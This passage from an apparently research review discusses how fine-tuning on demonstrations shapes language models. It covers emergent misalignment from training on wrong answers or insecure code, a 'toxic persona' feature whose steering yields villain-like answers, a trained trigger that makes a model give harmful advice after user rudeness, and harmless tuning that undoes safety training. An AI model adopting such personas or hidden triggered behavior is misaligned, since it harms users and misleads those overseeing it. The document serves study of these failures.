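The tuned model may have been faithfully imitating its demonstrator, GPT-4o instructed to give wrong answers. To test whether misalignment can emerge without a demonstrator, Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by RL, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Misalignment still emerged in several fields, even though the reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer. They infer that a general bad character is easy to specify, perhaps because the network already represents one.

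What a model learns from a demonstration depends on the prompt as well as the answer. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate reason, and it showed no misalignment in their main tests. Writing insecure code for a teacher who asks for it doesn't suggest malice. So a reviewer who reads only a demonstrator's responses can't tell what they will teach the model.

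Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad data in a fixed total of 6,000 examples. They saw misalignment in the health models when a quarter of the answers were subtly wrong, and mild misalignment in the code models when three quarters were. A competent pool of demonstrators should stay well below those levels, though the researchers caution that other work has corrupted models with much smaller fractions of bad data.

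The preliminary runs on benign human data may be more relevant, because vetted demonstrators mostly write good answers. After only 5 to 10 steps of tuning on such data, GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and gave some misaligned answers. Another version of GPT-4o already tended to suggest suicide to users unprompted, and tuning on benign human data made this worse. Nothing in the data would lead us to expect either result.

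### A villain from the pretraining data

To find out what tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then selected the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features whose activity on the test questions had risen most after tuning on wrong answers. They tried *steering* with each one, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while it wrote.

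Ten features had a strong effect. The strongest, called the "toxic persona", is most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat data on prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving it a new identity. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. In their written reasoning, the o3-mini models trained to give wrong answers sometimes named a persona they were playing, such as a "bad boy persona".

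The toxic persona is only part of the explanation. Steering GPT-4o with it made the model recommend more crimes but did not produce the inaccuracy that training on the wrong answers directly instilled. Each set of wrong answers also produced its own mix of bad behavior, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixes.

Later work has found similar features outside OpenAI. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models with public weights. Steering with single features made aligned models misaligned in up to 62 percent of cases and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents from a public pretraining collection for text linked to these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Showing that such stories cause the features would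 require training a model without the stories. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report that a persona direction also causes the misalignment in Qwen2.5 models.

The pretraining data included stories with villains, written by people who were not vetted demonstrators. A model that had been through all of OpenAI's usual training could still act like those villains, and fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples of bad advice about cars was enough to make it do so.

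### Good conduct from a few examples

The effects of training on good examples can spread just as widely. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and tuned it again on secure code. About 120 examples cut its misaligned answers to 0.1 percent, all from one ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, reduced them to 0.5 percent after 35 small steps.

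This is the strongest evidence in the section for vetting, since a few good demonstrations on one topic improved the model's behavior on many others. The improvement was less complete on a broader set of tests, where some kinds of misbehavior were still slightly above their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Demonstrations on another topic apparently did more to remove the model's general misbehavior than its specific habit of writing insecure code.

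OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o extensively as an assistant before later training spoiled its behavior, so the 120 examples probably restored an existing default. But LIMA's examples did not make the Llama-2 base models any less likely to answer harmful questions. These results suggest that a few good examples are enough when earlier training has already made good behavior the model's default, but not when the model has only been pretrained.

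### Did the model turn bad or lose its inhibitions?

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a LessWrong post, offers another explanation. On this reading, tuning on insecure code damages the training that OpenAI had added, rather than selecting a villainous persona, and the model drifts back toward simply predicting human text, so its output is sometimes as nasty as what people write.

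The post's writers trained their own copy of the insecure-code model and asked it questions they expected people and GPT-4o to answer differently, such as what it thought of God (the user claimed to be devout) and what excited it most when drunk. They collected 100 responses each from this copy and the original GPT-4o, then had GPT-4o judge how likely a person was to have written them. GPT-4o rated the insecure-code model's responses as far more human.

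Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, replied that this was the wrong comparison. All the models his team had tuned were less coherent than GPT-4o, including the one tuned on secure code, which was not misaligned. To support the new reading, the writers would have to show that the insecure-code model was more human-like than the secure-code one, which they had not tested. They acknowledge in the post that they can't explain the secure-code result, or why training on number sequences with sinister associations has a similar effect.

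Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by repeating their experiment on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before tuning, it scored 7 percent on their measure of misalignment because of bad behavior in a few narrow areas. Tuning on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o became after the same tuning, which suggests that the misalignment doesn't come from losing the habit of refusing.

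The result doesn't completely rule out lost inhibitions as an explanation, because OpenAI had still trained the helpful-only model to act as a polite assistant, and tuning could have damaged that behavior. In the RL experiments, helpful-only models became more misaligned than safety-trained ones, so safety training seems to offer some protection when a model learns from its own outputs. But damage alone can't explain why training on wrong answers causes broad misalignment when training on the same number of correct answers to the same questions does not. Lost inhibitions wouldn't help the case for vetting much anyway, because the demonstrators' conduct was only ever a layer over the base model if tuning on one topic can undo an assistant's restraint on all the others.

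### Behavior tied to the prompt's fixed parts

A third explanation involves shared tokens rather than character. Chat training puts the same markers around the user's and the assistant's turns in every example, and often the same system prompt (a block of standing instructions) at the top. A model might attach a behavior to these tokens and then repeat it on every topic because the tokens are always there. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* warns that a fixed system prompt, formatting tokens or a repeated phrase can make a model learn a behavior only under those conditions, and that this distorts research on emergent misalignment.

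The objection weakens one of the results above. In the control where every training prompt gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, the test questions presumably gave none. The model may have learned to misbehave only when a prompt includes such a reason. The experiment can't distinguish this from the other explanation, that writing insecure code on request is no sign of malice.

A small experiment reported on a forum in August 2026 shows that such a link can form by accident. Someone tuned a Qwen2.5 assistant with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 supposedly benign conversations. Qwen's software had silently added its default system prompt, which names the model and its maker, to every conversation. The tuned model gave misaligned answers about 5 percent of the time with that prompt and 2 percent without it. The original model gave none in either condition. The gap appeared in all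 three training runs. But this is one person's project on one small model, the experimenter wrote most of the test questions, and three of the 26 questions account for nearly half of the gap. The conversations may also have contained some harmful replies in their earlier turns. The result is mainly a reason to check for the effect in larger models.

Good conduct can also depend on format. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, it treated the request as a line in a code file and continued the file. But when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a document with instructions for making anthrax, also without the markers, it always changed the subject. Some of what Sonnet learned from tuning was evidently not tied to the chat format.

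Shared tokens can explain why a behavior appears on every topic, but not why the behavior changes from one topic to another. A model that had only learned to associate insecure code with the chat markers would write insecure code everywhere. To go from writing insecure code to threatening humanity, it would need something more, such as a persona.

### Story Imprinting

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests how far the Assistant takes on traits that no demonstration shows it having. The researchers tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 examples, each a user's request for a short story followed by the story. In every story, one human character asks another for advice. In most, everyone is polite and the advice is good. In 100 stories, the person asking suddenly insults the adviser, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

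Another model then played a user asking the tuned GPT-4.1 for help in 12 situations that the stories had not covered, such as a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping. The Assistant gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations in which the user became rude partway through, and in none in which the user stayed polite. For a model tuned only on the benign stories, the figures were 0.9 percent and zero.

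This real network behaves like the second careful speaker in the toy example. The researchers trained four copies and held 720 polite conversations with each, for a total of 2,880. If those were independent tests, a developer who tried only polite users would have been 95 percent confident that the rate of harmful advice was below about 0.1 percent. A reviewer might well have approved the training data too, since a decent person can write a story about a spiteful adviser. Demonstrators could therefore teach a model to do something that none of them would do.

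The second experiment used stories with no bad behavior. A helper gives good advice about spreadsheets or comforts someone in distress, and only the narrator's descriptions of body language hint at which task the helper enjoys. The researchers tuned the model Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 such stories, then asked it to choose between tasks.

| Stories used for tuning | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
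|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| No preference implied | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

No story mentioned logic puzzles, and no helper stated a preference. The model had learned a preference from its descriptions of other people's fingers on the keyboard and extended it to related tasks.

A tuned model is more likely to copy characters who resemble the Assistant. In one set of stories, when someone tells characters not to do something, helpful ones start talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. After tuning on both, the Assistant copied the helpful characters about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive ones about 10 percent. When a system prompt made the Assistant dismissive, it switched to crows. The researchers call this the *affinity effect*. Shared words or tokens don't easily explain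 it, because both kinds of character respond to the same trigger. A base model trained on the stories without chat markers also showed the effect.

The researchers also used the effect to study what kind of person the Assistant resembles. In stories that differed only in the name of a university on a cup or a sweatshirt, GPT-4.1 picked up the habits of characters from places like Yale 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for characters from less prestigious universities. Moral views transferred as well. When the characters from elite universities argued for putting future generations first, 54.8 percent of the model's answers did so. That fell to 21.1 percent when those characters argued for people alive today, and was 27.5 percent when the researchers assigned the universities at random. Developers don't train assistants to claim a Yale degree, so this looks like a trait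 that came along with the persona. But some of the specialists who write demonstrations presumably went to such universities, so the resemblance may not come from pretraining alone.

*Story Imprinting* does not fit neatly with the persona selection model, because stories about other people are not direct evidence of who the Assistant is, and no character in the pretraining data is likely to bring up bees whenever someone says "don't". *Story Imprinting* suggests that the network learns what to do in a certain internal state. If its state after an insult in a chat is similar enough to its state after an insult in a story, it behaves the same way. If so, even a thoroughly trustworthy persona can acquire a dangerous habit without otherwise changing, and tests of its general character would not reveal the habit.

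The tuning data consisted entirely of synthetic stories, whereas a real developer's data would contain many other things. Simple triggered behaviors survived when the researchers diluted the stories with ordinary chat data. In the affinity experiments on the base model, transfer was much weaker when the stories were part of a mixture resembling pretraining data.

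## Do behaviors that the demonstrators never showed remain in the model?

A tuned model can have a habit that ordinary tests never bring out, like the GPT-4.1 that gave harmful advice only after an insult. That habit came from a few stories in the tuning data. Pretraining teaches a model far more, including how to write a letter that cheats a grandmother out of her house. If the demonstrators always decline to write it, the tuned model will mostly decline too, but there are three possibilities for its ability to write the letter:

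- The ability is *erased* if the weights no longer hold anything specific to such letters.
- It is *untriggered* if some prompt would still produce the letter, but the usual ones don't.
- It is *relearnable* if no known prompt produces the letter, but a little further training does.

If a fine-tuned model declines every ordinary request for a behavior its demonstrators never showed, tuning may have erased the ability, erased part of it, or left it intact but untriggered. One prompt that produces the behavior is enough to show that the ability was only untriggered. If every prompt fails, a developer can count how many examples the model needs to learn the behavior, and compare that with a similar model that never saw an example of it. If both need about the same number, tuning erased the ability. If the tuned model needs far fewer, most of the ability was still there, and a number in between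 means that tuning erased part of it.

Researchers can also look inside the network. Finding that it represents swindling letters is weak evidence that it can still write them, since a model has to recognize a request in order to refuse it. The evidence is much stronger if deleting a few neurons makes the model write such letters again, because the rest of the network must already have been able to write them.

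### Small networks with known abilities

Researchers can't easily tell exactly what a large model learned in pretraining, so Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small networks and artificial tasks in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. In one experiment, they pretrained a network to count letters in a string, mostly a's, and then tuned it to count b's. Every string in the tuning data had exactly one more b than a's. The tuned network counted the a's, as before, and added 1, so it gave wrong answers when a string broke this pattern.

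Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an old ability a *wrapper*. The tuned network no longer reported the number of a's, but when they deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, it counted a's again and got worse at counting b's.

Tuned networks relearned to count a's in 100 to 1,000 steps if b's had been common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 if b's had been rare. A control network that had learned to count b's instead of a's took 4,500 steps, and succeeded only with a larger step size. After tuning with small steps, a simple classifier could still read the number of a's from the network's middle layers, but larger steps during tuning sometimes damaged this information.

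The same team ran a more realistic test on models that write simple children's stories. They pretrained the models on stories with features such as plot twists, used three methods to tune them not to write twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The control model had seen no twists in pretraining. The table shows the share of stories with a twist as retraining went on.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
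|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned by filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomization | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering with randomization reduced twists to the control's level, but the tuned model relearned them faster than the control learned them. Almost every percentage in the table is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 16 stories, so the smaller gaps mean little. The training loss is more reliable evidence, and in the tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached. These models could therefore relearn to write twists, though they were tiny and each tuning run had a single narrow purpose.

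### Inside larger models

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how the base model Llama-7B keeps track of objects. They described seven boxes and their contents to the model, then asked what one box contained, and it answered correctly 66 percent of the time. They found 72 attention heads (parts of the network that move information between tokens) that were enough for the model to match that accuracy with all the other heads disabled.

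They then tested the same 72 heads in three tuned versions of the model. In the version tuned on conversations, the heads reached 97 percent of the full model's accuracy. The other two versions, tuned on arithmetic, had improved to 82 percent accuracy on the task, and the heads reached 88 and 89 percent of the full model's accuracy. Random sets of 72 heads got almost nothing right. Arithmetic tuning also enlarged the circuit, which had 175 heads in those two models, including nearly all of the original 72.

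Tuning evidently built on what the models had learned in pretraining. But nothing in the tuning data trained them to stop tracking objects, so the result doesn't show what happens to an ability that demonstrators avoid using.

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (April 2026), Zhao, Gong and colleagues studied whole layers instead of circuits. They compared base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with their fine-tuned versions, using a similarity score that equals 1 when two networks represent a set of inputs with the same structure. In the largest model, the score stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers and fell to about 0.94 at the last. Weights also changed most near the end. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the final layer's weights changed about twice as much as those in the early layers.

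Zhao and colleagues infer that tuning overwrites old features in the last layers, while the middle layers keep what they learned in pretraining. Their measurements show where a network changed but are a poor guide to what it lost. Zhao's team also swapped blocks of layers between base and tuned models, but in the example they report, this moved scores on a general knowledge test by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to show where any ability is located. If the middle layers barely change, whatever they contribute to writing the letter has probably survived. But an average over ordinary test questions could hide a large change on a rare topic.

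### Harmless training can bring unsafe answers back

People who have deliberately undone a model's safety training have generally needed little further training to do it. Even developers who only want to adapt a safe model to a new task can undo its safety training by accident.

In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Safety Reversion Under Fine-Tuning*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) tuned six safety-trained models for 100 steps on Alpaca's everyday instructions. Before and after tuning, they gave each model the same 500 harmful prompts and had a classifier judge the answers. The last column of the table shows the result of adding a penalty during tuning, which is explained below.

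| Model | Unsafe answers before | After harmless tuning | After tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 5.2% | 18.3% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 2.8% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 1.4% | 15.7% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.2% | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.8% | 9.7% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 2.2% | 17.2% | 9.9% |

A model doesn't learn to do harm from Alpaca's examples. Any harmful knowledge in the new unsafe answers must already have been in the weights, so the earlier safety training had not erased it.

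Poppi and Lukas suspected that harmless tuning moves a model back toward an earlier, more permissive state. As a stand-in for that state, they tuned the base model briefly on helpful conversations without safety training. They then gave harmful prompts to this "helpful-only" model and to the safety-trained one, averaged each model's activations in one late layer, and subtracted:

`v = mean activations (helpful-only) − mean activations (safety-trained)`

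The result, v, is a direction in activation space. The measure for each tuning run was the model's net movement along v divided by the total distance its activations traveled between saved checkpoints. For the larger Llama model, this came to 29.5 percent over five runs trained after the test was fixed, and most of the movement was in other directions. In a comparison that kept the variation between prompts but removed the shared direction, 95 percent of results were below 6.8 percent.

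The penalty in the table discourages movement along v. It worked in all six models, but this is weak evidence that movement along v in particular makes a model unsafe. Penalizing movement along five random directions instead reduced unsafe answers by 9.3 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 for v in the same set of runs. Four of the five random directions helped.

Harmless tuning moved the smaller Llama model more toward the helpful-only model than toward the base model. Movement along v also favors openings that take up the user's task over openings that refuse. So harmless tuning seems to make an assistant more willing to go along with a harmful request, rather than turning it back into a predictor of web pages.

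A more conventional remedy was to keep training the model on safe responses to harmful requests alongside the new task. For the larger Llama model, this cut unsafe answers from 20.7 to 0.4 percent on the main set of prompts, but only from 63 to 29 percent on another set.

### Does the size of pretraining explain the pull?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to revert toward their pretrained behavior because pretraining uses much more data. They treat a model as a text compressor, because a model that predicts its training data well can also store that data in few bits. A network of limited size can't fit all the data perfectly, and the total compressed length is shortest when the network gives priority to the largest dataset.

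They then ask what happens when a small amount of new data joins the mix. Under their assumptions,

`rate of damage to the tuned behavior = Θ(k) × rate of damage to pretrained behavior`

where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the tuning data, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". For SmolLM3, k is about 6,000, so new data would damage the demonstrators' behavior thousands of times as fast as it damaged what the model had learned from the web. They compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

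The derivation assumes that the model trains on all the data at once, but developers train in stages, and the order matters a great deal. If only the amount of each kind of data mattered, demonstrations making up one token in 6,000 would hardly have turned the model into an assistant. It also assumes a particular statistical form for the data, and Ji and colleagues call this assumption the derivation's main theoretical limitation.

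One experiment saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected each version's answers to a set of prompts. Later versions were then trained on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three base models and three datasets. This fits a pull toward the pretrained state, but the earlier answers may also be easier to predict, and the raw losses don't separate the two effects. Some margins were tiny, and one comparison counted as a result in the predicted direction with losses of 0.1719 and 0.1721.

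They also tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on a larger number of positive reviews started out more positive, but their positivity fell faster and ended up lower. The decline was steep at first and then leveled off. They saw the same pattern with safe and unsafe answers. The early drop was steeper in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than in one with half a billion parameters, and steeper after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2 trillion.

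The effect of pretraining volume matches the size argument's prediction, but extra pretraining changes more about a model than the ratio k. The film review results are harder to reconcile with the argument. Ten times as many positive reviews make k ten times smaller, so on a simple reading the positive tone should have become harder to remove, but it became easier. Ji and colleagues explain that a model returns toward its pretrained state faster when it starts farther away. This is plausible, but it makes distance from the pretrained state more important than the amount of data.

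The effect of model size is also uncertain. In Poppi and Lukas's experiments, the largest Qwen model drifted the least, but the larger Llama model drifted more than the smaller one. They offer the difference in scale between training stages as one possible interpretation of their results, but did not test it.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an account that does not rely on the size of the datasets. In the toy example of "Sure", "Sorry" and "Ugh", one step of SFT lowered each alternative's logit in proportion to its current probability. When a developer trains on new data, most of this downward push falls on whatever the model currently does most. Leaving aside the pull of the new data itself, and under strong simplifying assumptions, the push on good behavior is

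`F = −s · C₊ + (1 − s) · C₋`

Here s is the probability that the response turns out well. C₊ is the collision probability for the next token among responses that turn out well, and C₋ is the same quantity among responses that turn out badly. Suppose s is 0.99 and C₋ is 0.1. If the model nearly always declines in the same words, so that C₊ is 0.9, then F is −0.89. If it declines in many different ways, so that C₊ is 0.1, then F is about −0.10, a ninth as strong.

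On this account, a model's refusal wears off more easily if the demonstrators all decline with the same stock sentence. Huang and colleagues varied the diversity of the tuning data, and their results were consistent with this. Their theory is an approximation for small steps, and it assumes that training on one prompt affects the others in a similar way throughout tuning.

They also found that a model whose safety training had worn off relearned it faster than it had the first time. The same effect may help explain why 120 examples of secure code were enough to repair a misaligned GPT-4o. Behavior learned from demonstrators apparently leaves traces too, so fast relearning alone can't show that behavior learned in pretraining is especially persistent.

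### Safety tuning mostly changes the opening

In 2024, Qi and colleagues reported that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, a pattern now called *shallow alignment*. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues measured this in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between the safety-trained model and its base model was about 1.8 at the earliest tokens and fell to about 0.5 by around the twentieth.

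Suppose a response has somehow got as far as "Dear Grandma". If tuning changed little beyond the opening, the model's predictions after that point are close to those of the base model, which would continue the letter.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute the pattern to how well the base model can already continue a refusal. Suppose the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.01 as the opening of a response, and each later token of the refusal a probability of 0.95. SFT raises the demonstrated token's logit in proportion to 1 minus its probability, which is 0.99 for "Sorry" and 0.05 for each later token, so it raises the logit for "Sorry" about twenty times as much. They prove more generally that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position is below a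 constant times √(2ε).

Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption with two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening for both kinds of response, but only to about 0.5. At that probability the push from training is still half its maximum, so the theory explains why later tokens change less but not why they would hardly change at all. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the data support only a soft version of their assumption. Bach and colleagues propose a different cause. In their account, the opening affects many terms of the loss because it influences every later token, while the training signal for later tokens is weaker because they depend on more context.

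A simpler possible reason is that demonstrators who always decline never write "Dear Grandma", so their demonstrations give the model no example of anyone stopping halfway through such a letter.

Other kinds of training can change the model's output across more of the response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports a high divergence from the base model throughout responses to harmful prompts, with little change on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before deciding how to reply. The effect of training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. These measurements show how widely the output has changed, but the model might still be able to relearn the old behavior.

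### Tuning also destroys abilities

Models often get worse at old tasks when they train on a new one, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Cohen and Hutter would expect this, since they argued that a network loses an ability once training on it stops.

*RL's Razor* (2025) compares how much SFT and RL make a model forget. The two reached similar scores on new tasks, but RL consistently preserved more of the model's performance on old ones. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the tuned model and the base model, measured on the new task. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting.

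The training algorithm seems to matter mainly because it determines which answers the model trains on. RL uses the model's own answers, so it tends to find a solution close to what the model already does. SFT uses someone else's answers, which may be far from anything the model would have written. *RL's Razor* reports that a model trained with SFT to copy what RL had learned forgot no more than the RL-trained model.

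*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but it reports a much weaker link between forgetting and the divergence. Across its models, methods and datasets the correlation was 0.52, so the divergence accounted for about 27 percent of the variation in forgetting. Noise may have lowered the correlation somewhat, because the study estimated each divergence from just 100 examples. The paper concludes that the relationship is not yet fully understood.

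Forgetting during fine-tuning is not a selective way to remove a harmful ability, such as writing scam letters. SFT on answers very different from the model's own will probably erase more, but it will also damage useful abilities. RL, which usually comes later, is likely to preserve more of both the harmful and the useful abilities.

Both studies measure forgetting as a drop in scores on other tasks, which doesn't prove that an ability is gone. Jain and colleagues' network also seemed to have forgotten how to count a's, but the ability returned when the researchers deleted a few of its neurons.

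A model is also unlikely to forget how to write the letter to the grandmother. Writing it requires a warm tone, some knowledge of property deeds, and a sense of what an old woman would find reassuring. Demonstrators use all of these in honest letters, so tuning reinforces them. A model would more easily forget a rare dialect or a long memorized document, which have much less in common with the demonstrations.

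## Does the demonstrators' skill cap the model's skill?

A demonstration shows both how an assistant should behave and how skilled the demonstrator is. For example, a contractor's answer to a legal question shows that an assistant should try to help with such questions, but it also reflects how much law she knows. A model could learn her willingness to help without picking up the gaps in her knowledge.

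Some safety arguments depend on gaps in the demonstrators' skill. When Cohen and Hutter considered an imitator that continues a story about an AI takeover, they argued that human authors don't know how to take over the world. That argument is much weaker if an imitator can become more skilled than the people it imitates.

### Can an imitator outdo the people it imitates?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that we have no reason to expect a model trained purely by imitation to generalize beyond the ability of the people it imitates. A predictor, by contrast, can write what a more capable person would write if the prompt implies that such a person exists. But even a predictor of humans is limited to the "max human" level, which is what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years.

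For an accurate imitator, the claim follows from the same inequality that limited how often a model writes the letter to the grandmother, with δ again the largest gap between the model's probabilities and the pool's:

`P_model(correct) ≤ P_pool(correct) + δ`

If the pool gets 60 percent of some questions right and δ is 0.01, the model gets at most 61 percent right, however much it learned in pretraining. Pretraining affects how likely the model is to imitate the pool that closely. A network trained from scratch has only the demonstrators' answers to learn from, while a pretrained one may already be able to answer correctly where the demonstrators are wrong. Reproducing their particular mistakes may then take more training than answering correctly.

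A model that imitates its demonstrators perfectly can still outperform them if the developer changes how it samples. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play chess from game transcripts, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They traced this to low-temperature sampling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that in some position the players choose the best move 40 percent of the time and each of three mistakes 20 percent of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model also plays the best move 40 percent of the time. At 0.5 it does so 57 percent of the time, and at 0.1 more than 99 percent.

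Low temperature works like a majority vote, so it makes a model's play worse when most players share a mistake. If 60 percent of players make the same blunder and the rest find the best move, a model trained to imitate them blunders 98 percent of the time when sampled at a temperature of 0.1.

Temperature also affects conduct. If one contractor in 40 would write the letter to the grandmother, and the choice depends on whether the response opens with "Dear" or "Sorry", a temperature of 0.5 cuts the model's rate to about one in 1,500. A developer can therefore get a model that is both more skilled and better behaved than its average demonstrator, provided most demonstrators play well and behave well.

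*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two more ways a model can outdo its sources. It can answer each question as the relevant specialist would, if specialists mostly write about their own fields. It can also combine what several specialists know into an answer that none of them could have given. The experiments use controlled settings, and the framework doesn't cover discovering skills that no source had. Still, a model pretrained on the web has learned from specialists in nearly every field, so it could outdo every contractor in the pool without being better than the best person at anything.

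### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested what happens when the demonstrator knows less than the model. Working at OpenAI, they used a small model as the teacher and a larger one as the student:

1. They tuned the small model on correct answers to a task, then recorded its answers to new questions.
2. They tuned the large base model on the small model's answers, mistakes included.
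3. They tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to estimate the best it could do.

Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), where "weak" is the teacher's score, "ceiling" is the score of the copy tuned on correct answers, and "result" is the student's:

`PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)`

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

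The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The tasks were chess puzzles, 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, and predicting which of several chat responses people prefer (reward modeling).

| Task | PGR with ordinary tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | A loss that reinforces the student's own confident answers |
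| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 with some teachers closer to the student in size | Teaching a chain of models of increasing size |
| Reward modeling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Tuning on the task's text without labels |

The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher and the largest student. None of the methods worked in every setting. The poor results on reward modeling matter most for assistants, since developers train them using predictions of human preference.

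The students beat their teachers because they imitated them imperfectly. With unlimited data, ordinary fine-tuning should reproduce the teacher's mistakes and reduce the PGR to 0. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the gap between the models was large. The student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the student had seen all the training data once. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have added 15 percentage points to the PGR, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

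This is a problem for a developer who wants vetted demonstrators to bound a model's conduct without limiting its skill. If the teacher scores 60 percent and the student 75, the inequality above implies that δ is at least 0.15 on those questions. The student's higher score shows that it doesn't closely match its teacher there, so the developer can't use close imitation as the reason to trust it on those questions.

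The confidence loss sharpens this conflict because it lets the student's confident predictions override the teacher's labels. Suppose the base model gives a high probability to "Dear" as the first word of a reply to the man who wants his grandmother's house, but the demonstrators write "Sorry". The loss would push the model toward writing the letter instead of refusing. Burns and colleagues scored answers to questions, not refusals, so their experiments don't show how often this would happen. A developer could avoid the problem by using such a loss only on questions of fact.

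Burns and colleagues give two reasons why human demonstrators might produce different results. First, the student models were pretrained on a great deal of text by people who do these tasks well, so their skill may have been unusually easy to elicit, whereas skill beyond any human's might be harder. Second, language models represent people in far more detail than they represent the quirks of a small model, so they may copy human mistakes more easily. Both reasons suggest that a pool of human demonstrators could limit a very capable model more than these small teachers limited their students.

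### What later work found

Later theoretical work has mostly explained why a weak teacher still limits the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower limits on the student's error and finds that the main obstacles are the teacher's errors and a training objective that rewards copying them. It recommends against training for too long, which fits what Burns and colleagues saw. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, tuning on a weak teacher's labels does not converge on the true answers as the amount of data grows.

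One remedy is to ignore the teacher's labels when they are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network that uses a model's activations to pick which of the teacher's labels to use. It warns that mistakes do far more damage when the test questions differ from the training questions, and that confident but wrong labels can make the student's training fail completely.

The largest reported gains come from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents look for better methods. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a test of chat preferences, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work.

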